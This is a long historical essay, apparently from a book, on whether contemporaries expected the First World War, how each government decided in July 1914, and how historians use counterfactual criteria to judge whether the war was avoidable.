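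Before 1914, Angell repeatedly denied thinking that economic ties had made war between the countries of western Europe impossible, though critics usually attribute this view to him, according to *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion* (Wyne, 2014). He wrote in the *Daily Mail* in September 1911 that war was "unhappily, quite possible", and even likely while people remained so ignorant of economics. In March 1913 he told the *Saturday Review* that he thought war "extremely likely", and that he would be an ass if he had taught otherwise. His preface of October 1913 describes the book's argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". He even rejected the claim that a war would ruin both sides, saying he did not quite know what the ruin of a nation meant.

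Angell went too far when he defended his allies as well. Angell (1912) wrote in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War*, "War is not impossible, and no responsible Pacifist ever said it was." Bloch had called war impossible in 1899, in his own sense of the word, and David Starr Jordan came very close to saying the same in 1913.

In 1912 it was already common to misread Norman Angell as saying that war was impossible. When the Balkan states went to war with Turkey that autumn, Winston Churchill mocked people who had called the danger of war an illusion, and the *Review of Reviews* ran an article called "The Débâcle of Norman Angell". Angell answered that he had called the benefits of war an illusion, not its likelihood. His own wording had made the mistake easier, because *The Great Illusion* has a chapter on "The Impossibility of Confiscation", and a hasty reader could easily take "impossibility"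 to apply to war itself rather than to profiting from it.

Ceadel (2015), in *Angell, Ralph Norman*, separates Angell's point about credit from his more contentious claim that new territory brings a country no benefit at all. If that is true, losing territory does no harm and there is little reason to defend it. Yet Angell, who had conservative backers to please, said he would not cut Britain's defence budget "by a single sovereign" until all sides accepted his thesis.

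Angell was clearer about forecasting than most of his critics. He argued that people act on what they believe about the facts, even when they are mistaken. Governments that wrongly thought conquest was profitable would still fight for it. Being right about this did not tell him when a war would come, and according to McMaster University's *Sir Norman Angell, a Lifelong Proponent of Peace*, the events of 1914 caught him off guard, as they did many of his contemporaries.

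H. N. Brailsford, a British journalist of the left, did make a forecast. In *The War of Steel and Gold*, dated March 1914, he wrote that he believed "there will be no more wars among the six Great Powers". He argued that the powers now quarrelled over mines, loans and railways outside Europe, and that these quarrels could not change who held any territory within it. He thought Europe's frontiers were final, except in the Balkans and perhaps on the edges of the Austrian and Russian empires. The war began in the Balkans four months later. Brailsford had not allowed for a quarrel over frontiers there drawing in all the powers.

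Brailsford also noticed a weakness in any forecast based on national interest. A war could be folly for a nation, he wrote, and still be "perfectly rational from the standpoint of a small but powerful governing class". This is close to Jackson and Morelli's account of biased leaders. But Brailsford thought this class wanted profitable concessions and preferred to get them without fighting. When one alliance was stronger, it took Morocco, and when the other regained the lead, it took Tripoli. His forecast depended on such bargaining continuing to work.

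### Those who expected war or wanted it

The German general Friedrich von Bernhardi held the opposite view. In *Germany and the Next War* (1912), he called war "a biological necessity of the first importance". He argued that nations, like species, advance by struggle, and that a growing people must eventually take land from others. He also argued that only force can settle disputes between states, because no judge stands above them. (As Fearon showed, the lack of a judge does not explain why states fail to reach a deal that would spare them the losses of war.) Bernhardi admitted that war interrupts industry and spreads misery, but he cared more about Germany's expansion and moral vigour, so showing him that war was expensive would not have changed his mind.

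His inevitability claim concerned war in general and gave no date, so a peace lasting until 1930 would not have affected whether it was true. His separate argument for acting soon was that the longer Germany looked on "with folded hands", the harder it would be to make up the other powers' lead.

Bernhardi's writing is also useful evidence of what other people thought. He complained that the Germans had become almost "too" peace-loving. Businessmen wanted no interruption to trade, every family had sons liable to serve, and most governments at least professed to want peace. He thought only a rude shock would wake the country's warlike instincts. He would have had little reason to write this if he believed his readers already expected war. The book caused a sensation and was in its ninth edition by the outbreak of the war. But according to the editor of a selection from Bernhardi's chapters,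 its ideas did not match the official views of the government or even of the general staff.

The diary of Admiral Georg von Müller is better evidence of the general staff's views. Müller attended a meeting that Kaiser Wilhelm II held with his military chiefs on 8 December 1912. Wilhelm had just heard that Britain would not stand aside while Germany defeated France. Helmuth von Moltke the younger, the chief of the general staff, said he considered war unavoidable, "and the sooner the better". Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted to delay it by eighteen months so that the navy could finish widening the Kiel Canal and build a submarine harbour on Heligoland. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse.

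That meeting took place eighteen months before June 1914, so some historians see it as a decision to postpone a war until then. Müller concluded that the result amounted to almost nothing. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was not there, and nobody drew up a timetable. The meeting is strong evidence of what Moltke wanted but much weaker evidence of a plan.

Moltke's reasoning follows the logic of a commitment problem. He thought Germany could probably win a war then but probably not a few years later, once Russia had finished its army reforms and railways.

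The historian Wolfgang Mommsen found that belief in an inevitable war extended well beyond the general staff. In an essay on this "topos", or stock theme, he traced its spread through German politics and the press in the decade before 1914 and argued that it helped to bring the war about. People who are sure that a war is coming have less reason to try to avoid it and more reason to look for a good moment to fight.

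### Did the men in power expect it?

Holger Afflerbach reversed Mommsen's phrase and wrote of a "topos of improbable war". His essay appears in *An Improbable War?* (Afflerbach and Stevenson, 2007), a collection edited to question the idea that the war was inevitable. He argues that if Europe's leaders had thought a great war unavoidable, they would have expected it soon after the Sarajevo assassination. Instead, its outbreak took them completely by surprise. They had assumed that nobody would risk such a catastrophe, and the strength of the armies on both sides seemed to make that assumption even safer. Even the generals who dreamed of a great war thought it unlikely.

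In Afflerbach's view, this confidence was a cause of the war. Some statesmen were so sure a great war could not happen that they acted without the necessary caution. Their belief weakened the caution that the prediction depended on.

Friedrich Kiessling makes a parallel argument, also in *An Improbable War?*, about the crises of the preceding years. He says historians have paid too much attention to what raised tension and too little to the efforts to reduce it. Those efforts had worked so often that leaders came to assume they would work again in 1914.

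Governments could also draw opposite lessons from the same crisis. In 1909 Russia accepted Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia after a blunt demand from Germany. German and Austrian leaders could conclude that Russia gave way under pressure, while Russian leaders could conclude that giving way had only brought more pressure and that they must not do it again. Each side became more confident that it could keep the peace by standing firm, but this could not work if both sides did it.

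According to essays in *An Improbable War?*, the outbreak also shocked observers in Japan and the United States. A French schoolbook from before 1914 may have expressed the usual opinion best: "war is not probable, but it is possible." In the same book of essays, Paul Schroeder argues that the rules of international politics had become so harsh, above all for Austria-Hungary, that war was essentially unavoidable by 1914. Matthias Schulz replies that a conference could still have settled the quarrel with Serbia, and he thinks Austria-Hungary did the most to destabilize Europe.

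The shock of late July 1914 is imperfect evidence of what people had believed, partly because the governments in Vienna and Berlin worked to create it. They kept their plans secret and let ministers and generals go on holiday as usual, and the Austrians held back their ultimatum until the French president had left Russia. People could also expect a war within a few years without expecting one that summer. Moltke, who had wanted war "the sooner the better", spent most of July at a spa in Karlsbad.

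Mommsen and Afflerbach may both be right, about different people or even about the same people on different days. Either belief can also lead a government towards war. The ultimatum in the earlier example is worth 10 if it succeeds and −30 if it leads to war, so it is worth sending only if the chance of war is below 25 percent. If an overconfident government puts the chance at 10 percent when it is really 40, it expects the ultimatum to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 and sends it, although the true expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6.

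Suppose a government fears a worse war, valued at −60, a few years later. If it puts the chance of that war above one half, waiting is worth less than −30, so even a certain war now looks better than waiting. This fatalistic government may start a war deliberately to escape a later one that might never have come. The overconfident government instead enters a war by mistake, and a better estimate would have led it to avoid that war.

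In Bethmann Hollweg's circle, the belief that war was improbable could become a basis for policy. His adviser Kurt Riezler argued in a pseudonymous 1914 book that the risks of a great war now outweighed anything a country could gain from it. Governments would therefore calculate wars instead of fighting them, and use their armaments to bluff. Riezler worried that a government might bluff so far that it could no longer retreat. Bethmann told the Bavarian envoy in June 1914 that a world war would topple many thrones, but he took the risk of such a war a month later.

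### What each government chose in July

The July Crisis is the name for the weeks between the Sarajevo assassination of 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and the outbreak of general war. These were its main decisions:

| Date | Government | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Germany | Promises to back Austria-Hungary, even if Russia intervenes |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary | Sends Serbia an ultimatum with a limit of 48 hours |
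| 25 July | Serbia | Mobilises, then accepts most of the demands |
| 26 July | Britain | Proposes a conference of four powers, which Germany declines |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary | Declares war on Serbia |
| 30 July | Russia | Orders general mobilisation |
| 1 August | France and Germany | Mobilise; Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3 August | Germany | Declares war on France |
| 4 August | Germany and Britain | Germany invades Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

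The ministers in Vienna chose a war with Serbia. At their meeting on 7 July the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, said that attacking Serbia might lead to war with Russia. Everyone present except the Hungarian premier, István Tisza, still thought a war better than a merely diplomatic success, and favoured demands that Serbia would have to reject. Tisza warned of a European calamity. He gave way a week later, and had his colleagues agree that the monarchy would not annex large parts of Serbia.

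The chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had been asking for war with Serbia for years, some twenty-five times in 1913 alone. The civilian leaders agreed with him only after the assassination at Sarajevo. Samuel Williamson, in *An Improbable War?*, finds that the Habsburg leaders had not decided on war before the assassination and would not have done so without it, and that German pressure was not decisive.

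Austria-Hungary's troop movements show that its leaders expected a war with Serbia alone. Conrad had a reserve army that he could send against either Serbia or Russia. He sent it south against Serbia, then had to bring it back across the empire when Russia mobilised, and much of it reached the Russian front late. The ministers had accepted the risk of war with Russia in principle, but the army had not prepared for it as the likely outcome.

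The German promise made that risk acceptable, and Wilhelm gave it before anyone in Berlin had seen Austria's demands. He told his officers that he did not expect a serious war, because the tsar would not side with the murderers of royalty and Russia was not ready to fight. Then he left for his summer cruise. The Austrian envoy, Alexander Hoyos, later recalled that Germany's deputy foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, had put the chance of a European war at 90 percent. Zimmermann may have said it more loosely, but if the recollection is roughly accurate, one senior official thought a European war very likely and supported the policy anyway.

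Bethmann seems to have been taking a gamble in which he could accept several outcomes. According to Riezler's diary, he said in early July that an attack on Serbia could lead to a world war, but that the alliance against Germany might break up if Russia backed down. The diary also says he called the policy a leap in the dark. Historians have disputed the July entries, which survive on loose sheets that Riezler may have revised. Separate evidence for a similar view comes from a letter that the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, sent to the ambassador in London on 18 July. Jagow wrote that Russia was not yet ready for war but would be in a few years. He said that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not run away if the fight came.

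The German government preferred a short war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. It was prepared to fight Russia and France, and hoped to keep Britain out. Its actions in late July fit these preferences. On 28 July Wilhelm read Serbia's reply, decided that it removed every reason for war, and suggested that the Austrians occupy Belgrade and halt there. Bethmann passed on the idea late and in a weaker form. The next day the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned that Britain might not stay out of a war between Germany and France. Within hours Bethmann telegraphed Vienna that Germany must refuse to let Austria-Hungary drag it wantonly into a world conflagration. But he did not threaten to withdraw German support, and on 30 July Moltke urged the Austrians to mobilise against Russia.

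Russia's ministers met in St Petersburg on 24 July, the day after the ultimatum. The agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, said that Russia's rearmament was incomplete, but that years of concessions had not made Germany more reasonable. He argued that firmness was dangerous but still offered the best hope of peace. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, agreed, and the council approved in principle a mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone. The generals then explained that they had no proper plan for a partial mobilisation, and that attempting one would disrupt a general mobilisation if Germany joined in.

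Tsar Nicholas II ordered general mobilisation on 29 July and cancelled it the same evening, after a telegram from Wilhelm. The following afternoon Sazonov persuaded him to reverse the decision, arguing that war had become unavoidable and Russia must not meet it unprepared. Nicholas understood what he was doing, and spoke of the thousands of men he would be sending to their deaths. According to Joshua Sanborn's essay in *An Improbable War?*, concern for Russia's standing as a great power decided the matter. Nobody was enthusiastic about the war, and the timing seemed very bad.

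The French government chose to stand by Russia. President Raymond Poincaré and the premier, René Viviani, had been in St Petersburg until the day of the ultimatum, and spent most of the next week at sea. They expected that a war between Germany and Russia would bring a German attack on France. On 30 July they asked the Russians to avoid anything that might give Germany a pretext, and kept French troops ten kilometres back from the frontier, partly so that the British could see who was attacking, but they did not make their support for Russia conditional. Peace did not look like the safe choice it was in Jordan's or Bloch's calculations, because if France deserted Russia in 1914, it might have to face Germany alone later.

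In London, Grey tried to arrange a conference while his cabinet was divided. He made France no firm promise and did not plainly warn Germany until 29 July. Historians still argue over whether an earlier warning would have restrained Germany or only encouraged France and Russia. The invasion of Belgium united most of the cabinet, and only two ministers went through with their resignations.

In his speech to Parliament on 3 August, Grey made a calculation very like those of the peace writers but reached the opposite result. He said that Britain, with its powerful fleet, would "suffer but little more" by fighting than by standing aside. Peace as it had existed in June was no longer an option, so he was comparing fighting with staying out of a European war that would hurt British trade either way. He was also badly wrong about how much Britain would suffer by fighting, since about three-quarters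 of a million British servicemen died.

### Whether anyone chose the war

No government chose the war knowing how long and destructive it would be. "No one chose it" is true in that weak sense, but this doesn't support the forecast that no one would choose war, because governments choose on the information they have. Historians disagree about the stronger claim that no one intended a war among the great powers.

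The German historian Fritz Fischer rejected this in *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961; published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*). He argued that Germany's leaders wanted the Austrian attack on Serbia, encouraged it, and knowingly risked a war with Russia and France in the hope of making Germany a world power. Some of the July evidence is hard to explain otherwise. On 27 July the Austrian ambassador reported that Jagow would pass on British proposals for mediation while advising Vienna to ignore them. In a later book Fischer went further and argued that Germany's leaders had been preparing for a war in 1914 since the war council of December 1912.

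John Röhl argues that German leaders started the war on purpose, and he pays most attention to the Kaiser. His essay in *An Improbable War?* traces the decision to Germany's political system and to Wilhelm's duplicity and recklessness. Admiral Müller's diary gives this view some support. On 1 August he noted with satisfaction that the government had managed to make Germany look like the victim of an attack. But a government that had only recently decided to accept war might also take care to look innocent. Wilhelm's note of 28 July, in which he saw no remaining reason for war, also counts against the view that he had been working towards one since 1912.

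Fischer relied heavily on a list of sweeping war aims that Bethmann approved in September 1914, five weeks after the war began, when the German army seemed close to victory. The list may therefore show what the fighting had made him want. The July documents better support the narrower conclusion that Germany's leaders deliberately ran a high risk of a continental war, which some of them would have welcomed, while others hoped to win without one. They were still to blame for that choice, because they had the power to stop Austria-Hungary in early July, when they would have given up the least by doing so.

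In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), the Australian historian Christopher Clark spread responsibility for the war among Europe's governments, calling its outbreak "a tragedy, not a crime". Serbian officers had helped the assassins. The French and Russian governments had come to treat a Balkan quarrel as a good enough reason for a European war, and Russia took military measures against the other great powers before Germany did. This matters to a forecaster, who has to watch every government that could start or widen a war. But it does not show that the governments were equally responsible. Clark's title also fits his evidence poorly, because most of the men he describes were alert, worried and calculating. They failed to see how far their opponents would go and how terrible the war would be.

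Another version of "no one chose it" holds that army mobilisation timetables were so rigid that one country's preparations forced the next country's, and the politicians lost control. The idea became popular during the Cold War, when strategists feared that a nuclear crisis might get out of hand in the same way. In his 1990 article *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, Marc Trachtenberg examined the documents and found little support for this account. The leaders knew in the last days of July that general mobilisation meant war. The German government had warned Sazonov on 29 July that further Russian mobilisation would make Germany mobilise too, and that a European war would then be hard to prevent. Sazonov pressed the tsar for general mobilisation the next day because he had already concluded that war was coming.

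Trachtenberg's argument is compatible with some leaders not understanding the military plans earlier in the crisis. The Russian ministers who approved a partial mobilisation on 24 July did not know how badly it would fit the army's plans. Bethmann may not have learned until the end of July that the German plan required an immediate attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège. The plans also limited what leaders could do. When Wilhelm briefly believed on 1 August that Britain might keep France neutral, he wanted to send the whole army east, and Moltke told him that it could not be done. But Germany had already decided to fight Russia by then. The timetable had more effect on where the war began and how quickly it spread than on whether it happened.

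Günther Kronenbitter's essay in *An Improbable War?* offers the strongest evidence against the view that foreseeing ruin prevents it. He finds that the chiefs of staff Moltke and Conrad both expected a great continental war to harm European civilisation for decades, and both knew they could not predict who would win. They prepared for it anyway because of how they understood their duty to their countries and to themselves. Conrad preferred a probable defeat to a dishonourable decline. On the day of the assassination, he wrote to his lover, Gina von Reininghaus, that the struggle would be hopeless but had to be fought, because such an old monarchy and such an old army could not perish without glory.

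Neither man had the authority to start a war, and Conrad's many earlier requests had not led to one. But once civilians began to consider war, they turned to these two for advice. In a memorandum that reached Bethmann on 29 July, Moltke predicted that the coming war would destroy the culture of almost all Europe for decades. In the same document he asked the chancellor to find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France meant to fight, because each day of delay worsened Germany's military position.

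## How historians test whether a war could have gone otherwise

Anyone who calls the First World War avoidable or unavoidable is making a claim about events that never took place. No document records what governments would have decided in July 1914 if the archduke had come home alive. Since the 1990s, political scientists and historians have tried to work out rules for judging such claims.

### Why a cause implies a counterfactual

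The sociologist Max Weber accepted in 1905 that nobody can name a cause without a counterfactual. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, quotes his reason: "in order to penetrate to the real causal interrelationships, we construct unreal ones." One of Weber's examples was two shots fired outside the royal palace in Berlin in March 1848, just before street fighting broke out. He gave the shots little weight as a cause because he thought the city was so tense that some other incident would have set off the fighting.

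A researcher with many comparable cases can check whether a supposed cause was present more often before wars than before peaceful outcomes. A historian of 1914 has only one case, and Fearon argued in 1991 that disputes over which cause mattered most then become disputes over which imagined alternative is more plausible.

Anyone who claims that the assassination was necessary for the First World War has to imagine the summer of 1914 without it. The claim that the alliances were sufficient for war doesn't imply that a Europe without them would have stayed at peace, since something else might also have been sufficient. The common picture of Europe as a powder keg treats the powder and a spark as each necessary for war and together sufficient. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, complain that scholars rarely work out what this metaphor implies.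 A historian who uses it has to say whether another spark would have come along before the underlying conditions for war faded.

A necessary cause is not always the most important one. A football team can lose a game because of a dropped pass near the end, as Levy remarks, but also because of any number of earlier mistakes.

### Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria to stop scholars from inventing whatever past suited their argument.

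Historians first specify what changes and what follows from it. "If the archduke had survived" could mean that the assassin, Gavrilo Princip, fired and missed, that he killed only the archduke's wife, or that nobody made an attempt at all. Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently to each. "No war" could mean no war with Serbia or no world war, for one summer or for several years.

The assumptions that link the change to the outcome must also be compatible with each other and with the change, a requirement philosophers call cotenability. Suppose someone argues that if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, because he was more hawkish than Kennedy. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow rejects this argument in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000), because a president that hawkish might well have sent American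 forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If that had brought down Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

Historical consistency, also called the minimal-rewrite rule, means changing as few well-established facts as possible. A few more readable ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000, so a historian can reasonably ask whether Gore would have invaded Iraq. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a much worse starting point, because whatever might have produced it would have changed so much else that nobody could credit democracy alone with preventing the Cold War. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, objects that even a far-fetched change can identify a real cause, but accepts that the rule is useful in practice because such a change may leave no similar cases for comparison.

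The reasoning should also fit established theories of how people and states behave. In *The Pity of War*, the historian Niall Ferguson suggested that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War, because a larger army would have made it more secure and more restrained. Lebow finds no grounds for this, since a stronger Germany might just as easily have been more confident of winning. And if Germany had added 300,000 soldiers and France and Russia had each responded with 150,000, the German generals would have been in the same position as before.

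Statistical consistency applies the same requirement to known regularities. Someone who claims that a democratic Germany would have kept the peace relies on the finding that democracies rarely fight each other, and has to answer critics of that finding's samples and definitions. Levy reports that Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found that successful assassinations of leaders affected the likelihood of war, while failed attempts did not. Since luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds, this is good evidence that individual leaders matter. It applies only loosely to Franz Ferdinand, who was an heir, not yet a ruler.

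The last criterion, projectability, requires the underlying principle to have consequences that scholars can check in other real cases. After 1962, many American officials and scholars believed that Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been firmer at the Bay of Pigs and over Berlin. They relied on the principle that firmness prevents challenges. Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, objects that its supporters made it untestable, because they credited firmness when no attack came and blamed a lack of firmness when a challenge did. Evidence from the Gorbachev years suggested that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve. He sent the missiles secretly because he feared an American invasion of Cuba.

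### Lebow's objections and his own list

Lebow thinks that strict criteria often require knowledge nobody has. No theory of international relations is generally accepted, so requiring consistency with established theory means little. Fearon proposed considering only causes very close to their effects in time and place. Lebow answers that this excludes most of the interesting cases, and quotes the political scientist Steven Weber, who said that if scholars knew enough to apply such a rule, "we would no longer need counterfactuals".

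The most believable changes are often accidents. The Duke of Alba fell ill while his Spanish army was besieging the Dutch town of Haarlem in the 1570s. His inexperienced son took command and refused the town's offer to surrender on terms, which prolonged the Dutch revolt. The revolt led Spain to attack England in 1588, and the historian Geoffrey Parker suggests that the defeat of the Spanish Armada opened North America to settlers from northern Europe. No theory of politics covers accidents like the duke's illness, but Lebow sees no reason to count that against the example.

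He proposed eight criteria of his own, leaving out statistical consistency and projectability:

| Criterion | What the scholar has to do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State the change, the outcome, the link and the conditions they need | Tetlock and Belkin |
| Logical consistency | Avoid a change that undercuts the link to the outcome | Tetlock and Belkin |
| Enabling counterfactuals | Check that whatever makes the change possible does not undercut it | Lebow |
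| Historical consistency | Make few changes, and realistic ones | Tetlock and Belkin |
| Theoretical consistency | Name the theories and assumptions behind the argument | Tetlock and Belkin, loosened |
| Conjunction fallacy | Remember that a long chain of likely steps may be unlikely | Tetlock, in later work |
| Interconnectedness | Say what else the change would alter | Lebow |
| Second-order counterfactuals | Ask whether history would have returned to its course | Lebow |

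To illustrate the conjunction fallacy, Lebow imagines Mozart living to sixty-five, changing the course of European art, weakening romantic nationalism and so preventing both world wars. If each of five steps has an even chance, the whole chain has about a 3 percent chance (0.5⁵). With eight steps, the chance falls to about 0.4 percent. A low chance for one alternative does not make the real outcome inevitable, because many other alternatives share the rest of the probability.

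Changing one fact about the past changes others, which is a problem for the political scientist John Mueller's argument that the Cold War would have stayed cold without nuclear weapons. Mueller goes through its crises, including the one over Cuba, to see whether any would have ended differently. But without nuclear weapons, the Cuban crisis would probably not have happened, because Khrushchev would have had little reason to send conventional missiles there.

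A second-order counterfactual is a claim that history would have returned to its course after a change. With better weather or communications, the Armada might have landed an army in 1588 and conquered England. But Parker and his fellow historian Colin Martin think the English would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon, because Philip II's successor was much less capable.

Lebow calls Mueller's world a miracle counterfactual, because it would require rewriting a century of science and politics. Plausible-world counterfactuals have to look as though they could have happened, and most of the eight criteria apply only to them. Miracle counterfactuals can still expose an assumption. Tetlock and Belkin's example is the claim that NATO would not have allowed the slaughter of the Bosnians if they had been blue-nosed dolphins, which makes a reader ask whether NATO acted late because many of the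 victims were Muslims.

### If Princip had not fired

The best-known test case is the claim that without the Sarajevo assassination, a general war would not have broken out in the following years. This is a close-call counterfactual, a claim that a small change would have produced a very different outcome. Experts who favour general theories tend to resist such claims. A version clear enough to judge is that if Princip had never fired, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and France would not all have gone to war before the end of 1917.

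A very small change in events could have kept the archduke alive. Several people had urged him to stay away. On the day, a bomb rolled off the folded roof of his car and exploded under the next one. Later the cars took a wrong turn and stopped to reverse close to where Princip was standing. Levy thinks the plot had been more likely to fail than to succeed.

There is also a strong case that peace would have lasted through the summer if Franz Ferdinand had not been killed. In his chapter of Goertz and Levy's collection, Lebow lists six effects of the killing that he thinks were probably all necessary for the war. It gave Austria's leaders a challenge they felt they had to answer and shocked both emperors. It removed the leading opponent of war in Vienna. It may have changed Bethmann Hollweg's mind about risking war, and it helped him win over Germany's socialists, who saw their country as the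 target of Russian aggression. It also let him and the Kaiser move towards war in small steps without feeling responsible. Samuel Williamson suggests that a different victim might have been enough to prevent the war. If Princip had killed the governor of Bosnia, Oskar Potiorek, instead of Franz Ferdinand, Vienna would have lost a supporter of war and kept its most influential opponent.

The claim about later years is weaker. Suppose that after a peaceful summer of 1914, the chance of a general war from some other cause was 10 percent a year. Peace would have had about a 69 percent chance of lasting until the end of 1917. At 30 percent a year, that chance would fall to about 29 percent. The assassination could therefore have been necessary for the war of 1914 even if a general war by the end of 1917 was likely without it.

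When asked in prison how he felt about so many deaths, Princip reportedly said that Germany would have found another excuse for war. He had an obvious reason to think so, since it would make him less responsible. Yoav Tenembaum, who tells the story in Perspectives on History (2015), distinguishes between saying that the war *would* have happened anyway, which is determinism, and saying that it *might* have, which leaves room for chance.

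### Lebow, Thompson and Schroeder on 1914

Lebow argues that three largely independent chains of causes met in 1914, and compares the outbreak of the war to a house fire that needed an unattended candle, a draughty window and a smoke alarm with a dead battery. Germany feared that it would soon be unable to defeat France before turning on Russia. Austria-Hungary felt threatened in the Balkans, especially after Italy's attack on Ottoman Tripoli in 1911 encouraged the Balkan states to make war on Turkey, and after Serbia doubled in size. Following humiliations abroad and unrest at home, Russia's leaders had resolved not to back down again. Lebow argues that if the Austrian and German changes of attitude had come two years further apart, Austria would have been less intent on crushing Serbia, or Germany less willing to help.

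The more independent the three chains were, the less likely they were to meet. Suppose that each of the three conditions held in two years out of ten. The chance of all three holding in a given year would be 0.2³, or less than 1 percent, if they were unrelated, and 20 percent if a single cause produced them all together. Lebow's own account links the chains, since Germany was readier to fight partly because its ally was declining. Their meeting was therefore probably less unlikely than it would have been if they were independent.

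The political scientist William Thompson puts more weight on the number of rivalries in Europe. With so many hostile pairs of states, a dispute within one pair could inflame several others. He draws on the idea of a "system accident", in which the parts of a complicated system interact in unpredictable ways. On his account, some spark was likely, though nobody could have predicted which one. The title of his 2003 article, "A Streetcar Named Sarajevo", echoes a remark by McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser. Bundy said that incidents like the 1965 Viet Cong attack at Pleiku, after which the United States escalated the Vietnam War, were like streetcars, since another would soon come along. Lebow replies that few incidents could have had all six of the effects he attributes to Sarajevo.

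Paul Schroeder asks what could have caused peace to continue in 1914, rather than what caused the war. Schroeder (2025), in *Prudence vs Recklessness*, says that scholars broadly agree on who started the war and disagree about what lay behind it. He looks for the changes that would have kept the peace, including options that leaders never considered, and concludes that leaders could not have made so many changes under the rules of the time. Levy considers this method as valid as changing one event and seeing what follows. But the number of changes needed depends on how long the peace has to last. Peace that summer might have required only that Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver know the route, while a settlement lasting a generation might have required new rules of diplomacy.

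Levy finds most of Lebow's account of 1914 compelling but disagrees about what would have happened if war had been avoided that year. Lebow thinks that by 1917 Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to give up its plan for a quick victory over France, adopt a defensive strategy and behave more cautiously. Levy replies that German leaders could foresee this, so they would have found another occasion for war before it happened. His argument is a second-order counterfactual that rests on a commitment problem. In Lebow's favour, German chancellors had rejected their generals' demands for war in 1905 and 1912, and had supported peaceful settlements in 1912 and 1913. Levy counters that the pressure for a preventive war grew as the opportunity ran out.

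The best evidence for deciding between Levy's argument and Lebow's would show when the men who could start a war changed their minds. Moltke had wanted war for years, so his opinions do not help. Levy's argument is stronger if Bethmann was already willing to risk a European war in the spring of 1914, and Lebow's is stronger if Bethmann became willing only after 28 June.

Testing Thompson's view means counting disputes among Europe's rivals to see whether they were becoming more frequent and harder to contain. Archival evidence that Vienna and St Petersburg were both willing to accept the same settlement over Serbia would weaken Schroeder's view. More than one of the three views could be right, since a war can be avoidable in a particular July and still be likely within ten years.

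### The same facts with the opposite ending

Lebow observes that almost any outcome can fit almost any theory in retrospect, unless the theory is very exact. Various scholars whose theories had not predicted a peaceful end to the Cold War later called it nearly inevitable. A mirror test can expose this problem. It consists of writing the explanation that a historian would have given if the opposite had happened, using the same facts. If peace had held in 1914, a historian in 1930 might have written:

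> A general war was never likely, though the crisis alarmed the newspapers. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers, and every treasury knew that a long war would be ruinous. The powers were also practiced at avoiding a general war. They had settled two quarrels over Morocco and one over Bosnia, and in 1912 and 1913 their ambassadors met in London and kept the Balkan wars from spreading. The size of the armies made every government careful. Vienna finally accepted a conference, as everyone had expected.

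The usual explanation of the war uses the same facts. Trade and the fear of ruin persuaded each government that the others would back down. Each past settlement left somebody humiliated and determined not to give way again, and the size of the armies made delay seem dangerous. Neither account is obviously more convincing, so the costs, the trade and the past settlements alone cannot show whether war or peace was more likely.

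A fact is evidence for one outcome only if it is more common before that outcome than before the other. In terms of odds,

$$\text{new odds of war} = \text{old odds of war} \times \frac{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{war})}{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{peace})}$$

Suppose one comparable crisis in ten ends in war, so the odds of war are 1 to 9. If the countries traded heavily in 80 percent of the crises that led to war and in 80 percent of those that did not, the ratio of the two percentages is 1, and knowing that two countries trade heavily leaves the odds unchanged. If they traded heavily in only 40 percent of the crises that led to war, and still in 80 percent of the others, the ratio is one half. The odds for countries that trade heavily are then 1 to 18, and their chance of war is about 5 percent instead of 10. A historian can find these percentages only by counting crises, however persuasive the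 story of any one crisis is.

Some facts are much harder to fit into a version of events in which peace held, such as the Austrian ministers' preference for demands that Serbia would have to reject and Germany's promise to back Austria. These decisions help explain the war, but governments made them after the assassination, so they cannot show that war would have come without it.

The test also works on a war that never took place. *The Great War of 1911 (updated)* (2016), a mock history on the blog Crooked Timber, starts from a real crisis, in which Germany sent the gunboat *Panther* to Morocco. In the story, the ship is destroyed and a general war follows. Ninety-three leading French and English intellectuals sign a declaration of support, as ninety-three German intellectuals did in the First World War. The narrator then wonders whether people might have come to see the *Panther*'s mission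 as a needless provocation if the ship had survived.

True history can seem too strange to believe, just as an alternative history can. In 1819 the Oxford clergyman Richard Whately published *Historic Doubts Relative to Napoleon Buonaparte*, which pretended to doubt that Napoleon, then alive on St Helena, had ever existed. Whately argued that newspapers made money from exciting stories, that few readers had met a reliable witness, and that a career with such enormous victories and defeats was too improbable to believe. He was mocking David Hume's argument that reports of miracles are too improbable to believe. The same objection applies to anyone who dismisses an alternative to 1914 merely because it sounds far-fetched.

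### Carr, Evans and the replies

E. H. Carr, a British historian of the Soviet Union, dismissed counterfactuals as a parlour game in *What Is History?* (1961). Levy summarizes the complaint that historians pick their turning points arbitrarily, guess at what would have followed, and arrive at a past that supports their own opinions. But Carr also wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution. Lebow notes that this implies socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

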